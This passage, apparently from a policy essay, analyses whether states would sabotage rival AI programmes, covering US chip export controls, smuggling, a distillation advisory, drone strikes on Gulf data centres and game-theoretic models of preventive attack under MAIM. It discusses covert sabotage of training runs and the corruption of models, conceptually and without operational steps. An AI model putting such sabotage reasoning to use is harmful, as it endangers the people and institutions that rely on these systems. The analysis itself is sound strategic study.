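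Public claims from one country can also conflict. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports the executive's view that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome American restrictions and that Chinese models rivalled American ones. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (January 2026) describes a much more cautious mood. Neither message is very informative, since a company may boast to win customers or play down its strength to win support. Technical claims can at least be checked. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* compares several of them with technical papers and supply-chain data. One is Meituan's claim to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips.

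Companies tend to advertise results and hide methods. Anthropic's redactions fit this pattern, since their stated purpose was to avoid helping competing developers, not to avoid alarming foreign governments. Ishida's able worker instead fears sabotage, which high output attracts. Most AI companies still seem to worry more about imitation than about attack, so they reveal more about their strength than they should according to the theory of sabotage.

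That could change if governments began to damage AI programmes because of what the programmes had published. Companies would then have a reason to hold back their best results as well. But a company that regularly released new models would attract attention if it suddenly stopped. As in Bas and Coe's model of a hidden weapons programme, a rival that learned nothing new for long enough might conclude that the danger had grown.

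## What have states already done to slow rival AI programmes?

The United States has made the clearest attempt so far, by restricting China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. It began doing so while its own companies were ahead and nobody knew how far China would get. In 2026 drones and missiles also hit data centres in the Gulf and Iran, but no attacker said the aim was to slow a rival's AI.

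In contest theory, sabotage is any costly act that lowers a rival's performance, so refusing to sell a rival a chip qualifies if the seller gives up income to hold the buyer back. Governments and lawyers use the word more narrowly. The chapter of the US criminal code headed "Sabotage", for example, deals with people who destroy defence material and premises or deliberately make defective ones, whereas an export control destroys nothing. China disputes the legality of the American controls, but its December 2022 complaint to the World Trade Organization concerns trade rules. The controls are still useful evidence about early action because a government that gives up sales to slow a rival, like a saboteur, must decide whether to act on a forecast or wait.

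### Chip controls since 2022

The Commerce Department's rule of October 2022 required a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the tools for making advanced chips. The department justified the rule by saying China could use the chips to design weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. Three weeks earlier, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had described a broader aim. He said the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

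That aim rested largely on a forecast. China had announced in 2017 that it planned to lead the world in AI by 2030, and an American government commission warned in 2021 that China might overtake the United States within a decade. The rule came almost eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Over the next four years, the evidence about China became much better, and the United States both tightened and loosened its controls.

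| Date | American policy | What outsiders knew of Chinese AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for top AI chips and advanced chipmaking tools | Great ambitions and strong research |
| October 2023 | Wider limits, covering chips that Nvidia had redesigned for China | Chatbots generally weaker than American ones |
| December 2024 | Limits on high-bandwidth memory and more tools | Early signs of strong reasoning models |
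| January 2025 | A plan to limit chip sales to most of the world, dropped in May | A week later, DeepSeek's R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 |
| April 2025 | A licence for Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for China; sales allowed again from July | R1 in wide use |
| December 2025 | Sales of the stronger H200 allowed, with 25 per cent going to the US government | Leading models among those that anyone can download |
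| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips to Chinese companies through foreign data centres | Heavy use of foreign clouds |

The first rule had a large gap. It covered only chips that exceeded two limits, one on computing power and one on the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia redesigned its chips to exchange data more slowly and went on selling to China. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reports that it trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 of these redesigned chips. The United States took a year to close the gap, and by then Chinese companies had bought many of the chips.

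The aim also changed. In July 2025, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, argued for selling China enough chips to keep its developers dependent on American technology. A dependent rival has less reason to build its own chips, but the sales give it more computing capacity in the meantime.

The rule now in force mainly restricts remote access to advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send these chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China and other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there will pass chips on. Buyers with American parent companies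 are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. According to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), the rule is meant to keep sensitive American technology from China and other embargoed countries. The Commerce Department announced it days before President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping, while the administration was divided over how to regulate chip sales abroad.

### What the controls cost

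Much of the direct cost falls on American companies. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion after the H20 decision of April 2025. That October, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said its share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. Nvidia has an interest in stressing such losses, though the write-off appears in its accounts. China also retaliated. In December 2024, a day after the new limits on memory, it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons. It suspended the ban in November 2025.

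Unlike an air raid on a reactor, which one country can carry out alone, export controls work only if other suppliers also refuse to sell. Japanese and Dutch companies make some of the most important chipmaking tools, so the United States pressed both governments to adopt similar restrictions, which they did in 2023. Without those restrictions, American toolmakers would have lost business while China might have been little affected.

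### Smuggling

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because people outside the trade know little about it. If most of the chips were as powerful as an H100, the median would exceed Epoch AI's estimate for the whole Horinger campus.

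On 3 December 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports that Huang also said Nvidia had complied with the controls and was strengthening its safeguards. Senators of both parties asked about Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore that is a major buyer of Nvidia chips. The Commerce and Justice Departments began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, as part of a wider inquiry into foreign companies suspected of diverting chips to China.

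The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, wanted the door to China "slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, also blamed the government for allowing Nvidia's sales (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang's admission of smuggling is significant because Nvidia has no reason to exaggerate the problem, but it doesn't show how many chips are smuggled. The controls still have some effect despite smuggling, because buyers of smuggled chips usually pay more and can't plan a large data centre around supplies that customs officers may seize.

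### Have the controls slowed China?

The best evidence that export controls on chips have slowed Chinese AI comes from China. In 2024, before DeepSeek became famous, its founder Liang Wenfeng told an interviewer that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. China's largest known AI sites also remain far smaller than the largest American ones, though that gap has other causes too, including how much American companies spend.

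R1 is the usual counterexample, but it only partly supports either side. DeepSeek trained its base model on chips that were legal when Nvidia sold them, so R1 is better evidence of the gap in the first rule than of what China could do under a tight one. It does show that a company with limited computing power can come close to the leaders through better methods. Controls limit the quantity of chips but don't directly affect algorithms, to which Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities. They have therefore probably limited how many experiments and users Chinese companies can support more than they have limited the quality of those companies' best models.

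The effect on Chinese chipmaking is harder to judge. In August 2023, Huawei released a phone whose main chip the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made with older tools, at a level of miniaturisation that the controls were supposed to prevent. China had been funding a domestic chip industry since at least 2014, so it would have tried to make advanced chips even without the controls. But the controls changed demand, because Chinese AI companies that had preferred Nvidia now had a strong reason to buy from Huawei and help improve its products. When the United States allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China again in 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it.

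The dispute over chip controls resembles the one over Osirak, where a raid may have made Iraq more determined to build a bomb while closing its easiest route to one. Here too, the two effects work at different speeds. China loses foreign chips immediately but gains a better domestic industry only over many years, so the controls could help the United States if the decisive advance in AI comes soon and harm it if that advance comes much later, such as in the 2040s.

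### Copying the leader

A company can also make up for scarce chips by distillation (training its model on the outputs of a stronger one). In September 2026, three American security agencies issued a joint advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the pieces of text that models process, from American models since at least late 2024. They allegedly did this through resellers that hid who was using the models, in breach of the developers' terms of use and "likely" with the Chinese government's knowledge.

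The agencies say this threatens American technological leadership. They argue that distillation is central to the six companies' strategy and makes development much faster and cheaper. They call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out what the company spent on distillation data.

Distillation is a standard technique, and the agencies accept in their advisory that it is legitimate and useful in research. They object to it being done on a large scale, covertly and without consent.

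The advisory's dates do not fit together as written. It says DeepSeek's campaign for V3 and R1 took place between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of copied models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek had also first released R1 in January 2025, months before the campaign's stated end. The agencies may mean later versions of V3 and R1. The dates matter for judging how much of R1's success came from copying.

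Distillation leaves the American models as good as before, so it is not sabotage. The agencies recommend something closer to sabotage when they advise American companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, so that the copied data is less useful. A company that did this would secretly damage a rival's product, though only if the rival was taking data against the rules.

If the agencies are right that copying is the core of the Chinese strategy, China looks less likely to take the lead. A follower can close much of a gap by copying, but it has nothing left to copy once it has caught up. The advisory therefore gives more reason to protect American models than to fear that China will soon overtake them.

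### China's own controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or key information systems. It would also ban exporting designs for certain AI chips built in layers. Most of the 40 technologies would go on a restricted list, and exporting them would require permission.

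The official purpose of China's draft export controls is national security. *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) reports a concern about "misuse and abuse" of the technology. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any country. Analysts quoted in Global Times, a state newspaper, say it also aims to keep core technology in China. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) instead presents the draft as part of China's competition with Washington.

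The draft would do little to slow American developers, who do not depend on Chinese models or chip designs. It applies when companies deploy restricted models abroad, but not when people access them over the internet, and it exempts technology that is already public. China seems mainly to be protecting its own technology, and the proposal suggests that Beijing now thinks it has AI technology worth protecting, which was much less obvious in 2022.

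### Attacks on data centres

Before dawn on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was also damaged. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, attributes that damage to debris from a nearby strike, but Iran's Fars News Agency claimed it was a deliberate attack. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that these were believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centres.

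Fars said that the Bahrain attack was meant to identify the role of such sites in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. The American armed forces use Amazon's cloud and have run Anthropic's model Claude on it for some intelligence tasks. But RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether these buildings did military work. It suggests three overlapping motives: hurting the Gulf states and American companies, weakening or probing military systems, and disrupting daily life, as happened when banking, payment and delivery services failed.

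Iran struck the Bahrain site again on 21 July, saying that Amazon provided services to American military intelligence, according to Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). By early August, Iran and the United States had together attacked at least five data centres in the region, including one in Iran. Amazon's sites in both Gulf countries were still offline in September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026).

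RUSI suggests that one motive was to scare off technology companies and so spoil the Gulf states' plans to become a centre for AI. But Iran wanted to make the war expensive for its enemies and the countries hosting them, which it could do just as well by hitting a refinery as a data centre. It was not competing with the Gulf states to build better models.

The strike on Sharif University of Technology in Tehran on 6 April is the only one of these attacks for which anyone has directly alleged an AI motive. It destroyed the university's computing centre, which supported Iran's AI platform. Al Jazeera's *Top university says US-Israel attack targeted Iran’s progress, AI learning* quotes the university's president, Masoud Tajrishi, as saying that the enemy "did not want us to achieve AI technology". Staff had been training models in Persian for two years.

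That is the victim's interpretation. An AI motive at Sharif is possible, but other evidence makes a military one more likely. Tajrishi's own open letter, published by Sharif University of Technology (2026), condemns an attack on science and civilian infrastructure and does not mention AI. The Boston Globe's *Iranians condemn strike on a top university* (2026) reports that neither the United States nor Israel took credit, and that a student newsletter said parts of the affected area were used for drone research. *As Iran shows, dual-use research risks making campuses military targets* (Ramezani, 2026) reports that the bombs also destroyed a Sharif institute under American sanctions for alleged links to drones. More than 30 Iranian academic and research institutions had been attacked by then, including a public health laboratory. Israel did explain a strike on another campus, Imam Hossein University,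 saying that it had targeted weapons production and development, according to Arab News' *Israeli army says struck Tehran university run by Iran Guards*.

Bombing is the easiest kind of attack to see. RUSI also mentions American and Israeli cyber attacks on Iran's digital infrastructure. A covert operation against a training run could pass for an ordinary fault, much as Stuxnet did at first, so the public record is weak evidence of how often states have tried one.

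### Why the leader acted first

The chip controls fit one prediction of contest theory quite well. In Amegashie and Runkel's knockout contest, the strongest player acts against the second strongest before the two meet, and the United States acted against the country most likely to catch up with it. But China was also its main military rival, and the Commerce Department's stated reasons in 2022 would have applied even if China had no chance of leading in AI. The January 2025 plan helps separate the two motives, because it would have capped sales to many friendly countries while leaving the closest allies almost unrestricted, however good their AI researchers were. The choice of which countries to limit seems to have depended at least as much on distrust as on their strength.

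The timing also differs from Amegashie and Runkel's model, in which the strongest player has one chance to interfere. Washington has repeatedly changed its rules as it learned more. Acting on a weak forecast makes sense when a government gives up little by acting and can correct the policy later. Under the simple rule for a single attacker, the less the government gives up by acting early, the lower the probability of danger needed to justify acting. The same government could therefore reasonably restrict chips in 2022 and refuse to consider anything violent.

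A licence requirement is only partly reversible, however. Washington can resume sales, but it can't give back the years Chinese companies went without the chips or undo what Huawei learned from serving those companies. By arranging to take a quarter of the proceeds from H200 sales, the US government also gave itself a financial reason to keep supplying the rival it had set out to slow.

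## Would states attack a rising AI programme early?

A state may well try to sabotage a rival's AI programme covertly before anyone knows how powerful it will become, but nuclear powers are unlikely to bomb each other's data centres because of a forecast. No government has openly attacked an AI programme to stop a rival from becoming dominant, so the evidence consists of arguments, models and role-playing games. Analysts disagree most about whether AI could put one state so far ahead that its rivals could not catch up or survive.

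### The case for not waiting

The best-known argument for early action comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). A rival that controlled superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate other states. If the rival lost control of it, everyone would be in danger. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect states to disable a threatening project before the rival can turn it into a weapon. States would begin by covertly sabotaging the training of models, and could go on to damage data centres.

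They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If every state knows that a bid for dominance would provoke sabotage, none should attempt it. A long period without attacks would therefore fit the theory as well as a series of attacks would. A better test is whether fear of sabotage is restraining the leading programmes, and there is little sign that it is. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the American research organisation RAND, Mazarr describes a "breakneck pace" of AI investment in both the United States and China.

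The case for attacking early depends on AI self-improvement. If AI systems took over most AI research, each generation could speed up work on the next, and a small lead might grow faster than rivals could respond. A late attack would then fail, so striking early would make sense even when the danger is uncertain.

### How far ahead could one state get?

The American congressman Michael McCaul said after briefings on the latest models that China was "three to five months behind us" (Defense One, 2026). That is one politician's judgement, but it helps show how faster progress would change the effect of a fixed lag. The table assumes that both countries follow the same path and that China stays the same number of months behind, and it shows China's capability as a share of America's at different rates of progress. The figures are illustrative, since no scale measures AI capability in units that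 double.

| Time for capability to double | Three months behind | Five months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 84% | 75% |
| 6 months | 71% | 56% |
| 3 months | 50% | 31% |
| 1 month | 13% | 3% |

A capability gap that hardly matters at today's pace could become enormous if AI began improving itself. But China would still reach America's present level three to five months later, unless the United States used those months to stop it. To put its lead out of reach, the leader therefore needs both fast progress and the ability to do something irreversible before the follower reaches that level.

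James Fearon, whose model of bargaining explains the commitment problem, doubts that it could. He argues this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Fearon means his argument to cover superintelligence as well as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work.

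To conquer a state with well-protected nuclear weapons, the owner of AGI would need either a first strike that destroyed all of them or an almost perfect defence. A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks at about the same time, and nobody could rehearse it. If it took 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of working, the chance that they all worked would be only about 37 per cent. A defence would have to cope with decoys, missiles that change course unpredictably, and weapons that arrive by some other route.

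Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion. He compares conflict between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, which goes to the side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war. In the all-pay auction model, having more ability is equivalent to valuing the prize more. Nuclear weapons weaken that equivalence, because better AI does not make a state more willing to lose its cities.

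Whether states would attack early depends heavily on whether superintelligence would let its owner win a war almost without loss. Hendrycks and colleagues fear this situation, while Fearon thinks it very unlikely. Under Powell's condition for war between very patient states, a war that would destroy half of all future benefits is not worth fighting even to prevent a complete reversal of power, from certain victory to certain defeat. The weaker state could still bargain after the reversal, because the stronger one would also want to avoid such a war. But this assumes that a later war would be just as destructive for the winner. If the stronger state could win almost without loss, the weaker one could expect next to nothing after the reversal, and even a terrible war now might look better.

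Fearon acknowledges limits to his argument. Nuclear weapons would be little use against an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, although he considers this fanciful. The first state to use AGI in battle might also seize disputed territory; his example is a Chinese attack on Taiwan. A state could therefore lose a good deal from a rival's AGI even if it didn't face conquest.

Others doubt that a decisive lead would appear at all. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection, expect the major powers to reach important milestones too close together for any one of them to reshape the international order. Even a state that got ahead would be unsure how large its lead was or how long it would last. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and much earlier in some fields than in others. It would also take time to test discoveries and manufacture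 new weapons.

These delays are a good reason to doubt that a lead of a few months in AI would quickly become military dominance. They apply less to cyber attacks, which need no new factories. A leader could use better cyber tools to hold back the follower's AI programme and so make a short lead last.

### What leaders believe

A state that wrongly believed AGI would make its rival invincible would have the same reason to attack as one that was right. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, makes this point in a chapter on averting attacks against AGI development. In earlier work he identified four powers that enthusiasts expect AGI to bring:

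- military and cyber capabilities that other states cannot resist
- defences that make their owner invulnerable, even to a large nuclear attack
- explosive economic growth
- control of information good enough to manipulate a rival's politics.

Fearon's chapter gives reasons to doubt that any of the four would bring lasting dominance over a nuclear power, but those reasons protect a country only if its rival's leaders accept them.

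In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) set out a framework of variables that shape the pressure for preventive war and apply it to three scenarios. They conclude that the probability of war is low. If a preventive war did occur, they think it would more likely be fought to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. They reach the same conclusions about preventive attacks in a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

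The finding about monopolies reverses the usual picture of MAIM, in which the state that is behind attacks the leader. It is plausible because a state that already has AGI knows that AGI is possible and how useful it is, and because such a state is likely to be stronger than its target, like most attackers of nuclear programmes and the saboteur in Amegashie and Runkel's knockout contest. But a monopolist would also have gentler options, such as restricting chips or staying ahead.

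In *Import AI 430*, Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, discusses what the RAND research implies for people who advise governments. He summarises it as finding that the AI race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Explaining the technology to leaders may therefore make them more willing to attack, but keeping quiet would leave them unprepared if powerful AI arrived anyway. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential while its rival feels insecure, but admits that the American government has little say in this compared with companies seeking investment.

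When Mazarr wrote his essay in early 2026, beliefs in Washington and Beijing did not seem to favour an attack. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay ahead. Most reports suggested Chinese experts saw a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. Mueller adds that China might be content to follow closely and copy, in which case an attack would damage the source it wanted to copy from. Its leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

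Such views could change quickly. Mueller assumed in 2025 that AGI would not appear before the 2030s and would then take more than a few years to spread through economies and armed forces. Most forecasts of AI progress have since proved too slow, so governments may have less time than he expected to decide what they believe.

### When would a state attack?

Even a government convinced of the danger would have trouble deciding when to attack. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller criticised MAIM, arguing that AI development has no obvious threshold at which to attack. Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress could ever be good enough to justify starting a war. Under MAIM, both sides would have to stay ready to attack first. Each would watch the other with growing suspicion, and a false alarm could set off a conflict. Mazarr contrasts this with the Cold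 War nuclear standoff, which was stable because neither side could attack first and escape retaliation.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, collects the main objections and replies. Delaney agrees that there are no clear red lines. The usual candidate is AI that speeds up AI research, but the speed-up would be gradual, and whoever was ahead could add computing power so slowly that no single step seemed worth provoking a crisis over.

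One reply is that an unclear red line can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none ever would. The comparison is imperfect because air defences can detect an intruding aircraft within minutes, while a rival may learn of an important AI advance months later or never. Uncertainty may make the leading state more careful, but it doesn't help its rival decide when to act.

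Delaney's other reply is that attacks can show where the attacker's red lines are. A state would begin with cyber attacks and minor sabotage, which would warn the leader and leave time to negotiate. This is an argument for taking small actions early. But a warning works only if the leader knows who sent it. The leader learns nothing about the attacker's red lines if the damage looks like an ordinary fault, and an attacker that makes its responsibility clear invites retaliation.

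Agreed rules could supply the missing threshold. In his chapter, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, distinguishes attacking a rival out of fear from threatening action against a state that has broken defined safety standards. He proposes that several states issue such threats together, and only in extreme cases. Compliance would be hard to check. Brundage thinks outward signs alone are unlikely to reveal whether a data centre is doing permitted work, so inspectors would need other methods, such as accounting for how companies use their chips.

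Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the greatest danger lies in a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when states may misjudge one another. A faster and more open race could then be safer than a slow one if the main risk is a mistaken attack. But the commitment problem would remain, because clear evidence that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage could be the strongest reason to attack it.

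### Could an attack work?

Mazarr considers the threat behind MAIM not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also argues that a state that reached superintelligence before the attack came could use it to block the attack. This second objection suggests that the threat won't deter a state that expects to reach superintelligence first, but also that a state determined to attack should not wait.

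Delaney answers that computing power is highly concentrated and fairly easy to damage. The two disagree partly because they consider different aims for an attack. To halt American AI, China would have to disable a large part of a varied private industry. To delay the leading project by a few months, it might need to damage only a few sites, or corrupt a model so that its developers no longer trusted it.

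In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) treat a standoff of this kind as one of four possible futures for AI. They argue that it is stable only while states can see and sabotage one another's projects. Security would have to keep models away from terrorists while still being weak enough for foreign governments to get in. They rate the risk of war in this future as high.

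Barnett and Scher thought both conditions probably held in 2025, because training a leading model required many thousands of advanced chips. The conditions seem less likely to hold now. Kaplan's figures suggest that a developer could train a leading model in weeks at a site much smaller than the largest, so rivals may not know which data centre to attack or when. Developers also have a strong reason to improve their security, since a government could use the same weakness to sabotage a model or steal it.

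Delaney puts numbers on the whole argument, with the United States as the leader and China as the possible attacker.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, Chinese attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If both are true, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

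Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent, which Delaney presents as the chance that the process slows AI by at least six months. But the second claim already includes a delay of that length, so by Delaney's definitions the chance of a six-month delay from attacks is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 per cent, whatever the United States does next.

The figures are one analyst's judgement, and lowering each estimate by ten points would cut the 42 per cent to 30 and the 25 per cent to 15. The claims are also not independent, as Delaney recognises, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back. The 42 per cent is compatible with Burdette and Demelash's view that war is improbable, since Delaney counts cyber attacks and covert sabotage as well as missile strikes.

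### A game between two powers

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a series of games between the United States and China. The simplest is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so the equilibrium is mutual sabotage, although both would do better under mutual cooperation, which brings the most economic growth. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, also model the race as a prisoner's dilemma.

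The payoffs below are invented to show how such a game works. The first number in each pair is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese one.

| | China holds back | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| United States sabotages | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 5 by sabotaging and 4 by holding back. If China sabotages, the United States gets 2 by sabotaging and 1 by holding back. Sabotage is better for the United States either way, and the same is true for China, so both sabotage and each gets 2.

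Root then adds three complications, each of which makes the rivalry less stable: powerful new weapons that AGI might make possible, repeated play, and preemptive strikes. The result for repeated play may seem surprising, because players who meet again can usually punish sabotage. With the payoffs above, and with each side threatening to sabotage in every later round after a single betrayal, cooperation can last if both value the next round at a third or more of the present one. If a new weapon raised the lone saboteur's payoff from 5 to 8, they would have to value it at two thirds or more. If the weapon also left the victim unable to retaliate, the threat of later punishment would not deter sabotage.

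Root's last version includes dangers that build up for both sides and could make cooperation possible, such as misuse of AI, its spread to other groups, and systems that don't do what their makers intend. Suppose any sabotage speeds up a reckless race and so adds an expected loss of 2 for each side. A state facing a peaceful rival then gets 3 by sabotaging and 4 by holding back, so it prefers to hold back. But if it expects the rival to sabotage, it gets 0 by sabotaging too and −1 by holding back. Peace and mutual sabotage are now both equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each side expects of the other.

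A shared fear of AI can therefore prevent early attacks only if each state believes that the other shares the fear and will act on it. Delaney expects that if China were worried enough to attack, it would also be willing to limit its own programme in return for an American slowdown, which would make a deal easier. China would find it much harder to win American restraint if it attacked while continuing to race.

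Role-playing exercises allow more choices than a game with two moves. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes one in which teams play governments and technology companies. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI, and the game's developers say their concern about this has grown over time. The laggard attacks, as in MAIM but not in Burdette and Demelash's most likely case. However, the players risk nothing real and the game encourages them to assume that AI will be powerful, so the exercise is better evidence that people find the logic of an early attack persuasive than that a government would act on it.

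### How well do the contest models fit?

Most of these analyses have only two rivals, so neither has to choose a target, but other states could also act. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia has little hope of competing. This does not fit the knockout model, in which a player with no prospect of winning gains nothing from choosing who does. States are different because a government that would suffer under one country's dominance has a motive for sabotage even if it can never lead.

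Several American companies are also close to the front, so if China damaged one, the others could continue and might hire its staff. Mueller considers the size and variety of American AI a natural defence. Merging the companies' work into one national project would weaken that defence, because rivals would then know what to attack and when to worry.

The number of prizes matters as much as the number of players. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, treats the race as winner-takes-all, with an advantage that would last almost forever. It concludes that each side will rush to launch an unsafe system before the other can. Gürtler and Münster's race model offers some support for this. In it, the prospect of a safe lead can make players hurry instead of sabotaging one another early, unless one player is clearly faster and the others can still stop it.

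AI may instead offer several prizes. An article by Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre, mentioned by the editors of the Perry World House and RAND collection, describes five separate AI races between the United States and China. A country could have the best models and still fall behind in putting them to use. With several prizes, second place would be worth having, and a state would lose less by letting its rival win one race. The case for an early attack is weaker the more AI resembles electricity, which many countries used profitably without inventing it.

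In a close AI race, even brief damage could change who leads at the decisive moment. If China is three to five months behind, a six-month delay to American AI would put China one to three months ahead, provided its own work continued. A delay of a few months meant little to a nuclear programme that was still years from a bomb.

The United States could delay China's programme in return. Equal delays would restore the old gap, so the threat of retaliation should discourage an attack meant to take the lead. It would do less to deter a state that mainly wanted to stop a more advanced rival. Mueller and his colleagues have compared such an attack to giving up a rook to take a queen in chess.

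### Making attacks less attractive

Two RAND proposals try to reduce the motive for attack without relying on threats of sabotage. Mazarr calls his "Resilient Equilibrium". Under it, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, improve their intelligence about AI, keep investing so that neither fell far behind, and make their infrastructure harder to damage. He concedes that promises alone would not be enough because the two countries trust each other so little.

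Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasise resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to protect its AI industry and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, whatever course the technology takes. Their strategy aims neither to win the race nor to slow it down. They see danger in the very belief that the first state to reach AGI would gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

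Resilience on either side discourages an early attack, because a well-protected programme is a less tempting target and a state that could survive its rival's progress has less reason to attack. Mueller notes that most protective measures add little to a country's ability to attack others, so they should not alarm a rival as new missiles would.

However, protection takes time to build. A rival that expected the leader's data centres to move underground in two years might attack while they were still exposed, much as Israel bombed Osirak before the reactor started. The danger is greatest for a leader that is also close to a breakthrough. Adding spare capacity and improving ways to trace attacks would provoke rivals less than suddenly trying to make the whole programme invulnerable to attack.

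Supporters of MAIM face the opposite problem, because their standoff works only if programmes remain open to sabotage. Delaney lists measures that would help, including less than maximum cyber security and data centres far from towns. Mueller points out that private companies own most American AI, which makes deliberately keeping it vulnerable politically hard.

### Covert sabotage, open strikes and war

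The case for acting early is strongest for covert sabotage. A state can begin with little evidence of a threat, since it risks relatively little and can stop if the threat fades. Mueller observes that good defences discourage attacks only if attacking takes substantial resources. When an attempt takes few resources, a state may try even if it will probably fail. Threats of punishment also do little to deter an attacker that expects to stay hidden. Cyber attacks between rival states are already common, so a government would not have to break a long-standing taboo.

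A state does not need to be nearly as sure of the danger from a rival to justify covert sabotage as to justify bombing. Suppose, using arbitrary numbers, that a rival's dominance would harm a state by 100 and no later attack could succeed. Covert sabotage that harms the attacker by 2 and prevents a tenth of the harm from dominance is worthwhile if the chance of dominance is above 20 per cent. An open strike that harms the attacker by 40 and prevents half of the harm from dominance requires a chance above 80 per cent. A nuclear war that harms the attacker by more than 100 is never worthwhile.

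Covert sabotage may also achieve little. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations. He expects AI to change this, mainly by easing the shortage of expert staff that has limited them. The leader in AI would probably benefit first. It would then have both a lead to protect and better means of sabotage than its rivals, which is another reason to watch the leader as closely as the laggard.

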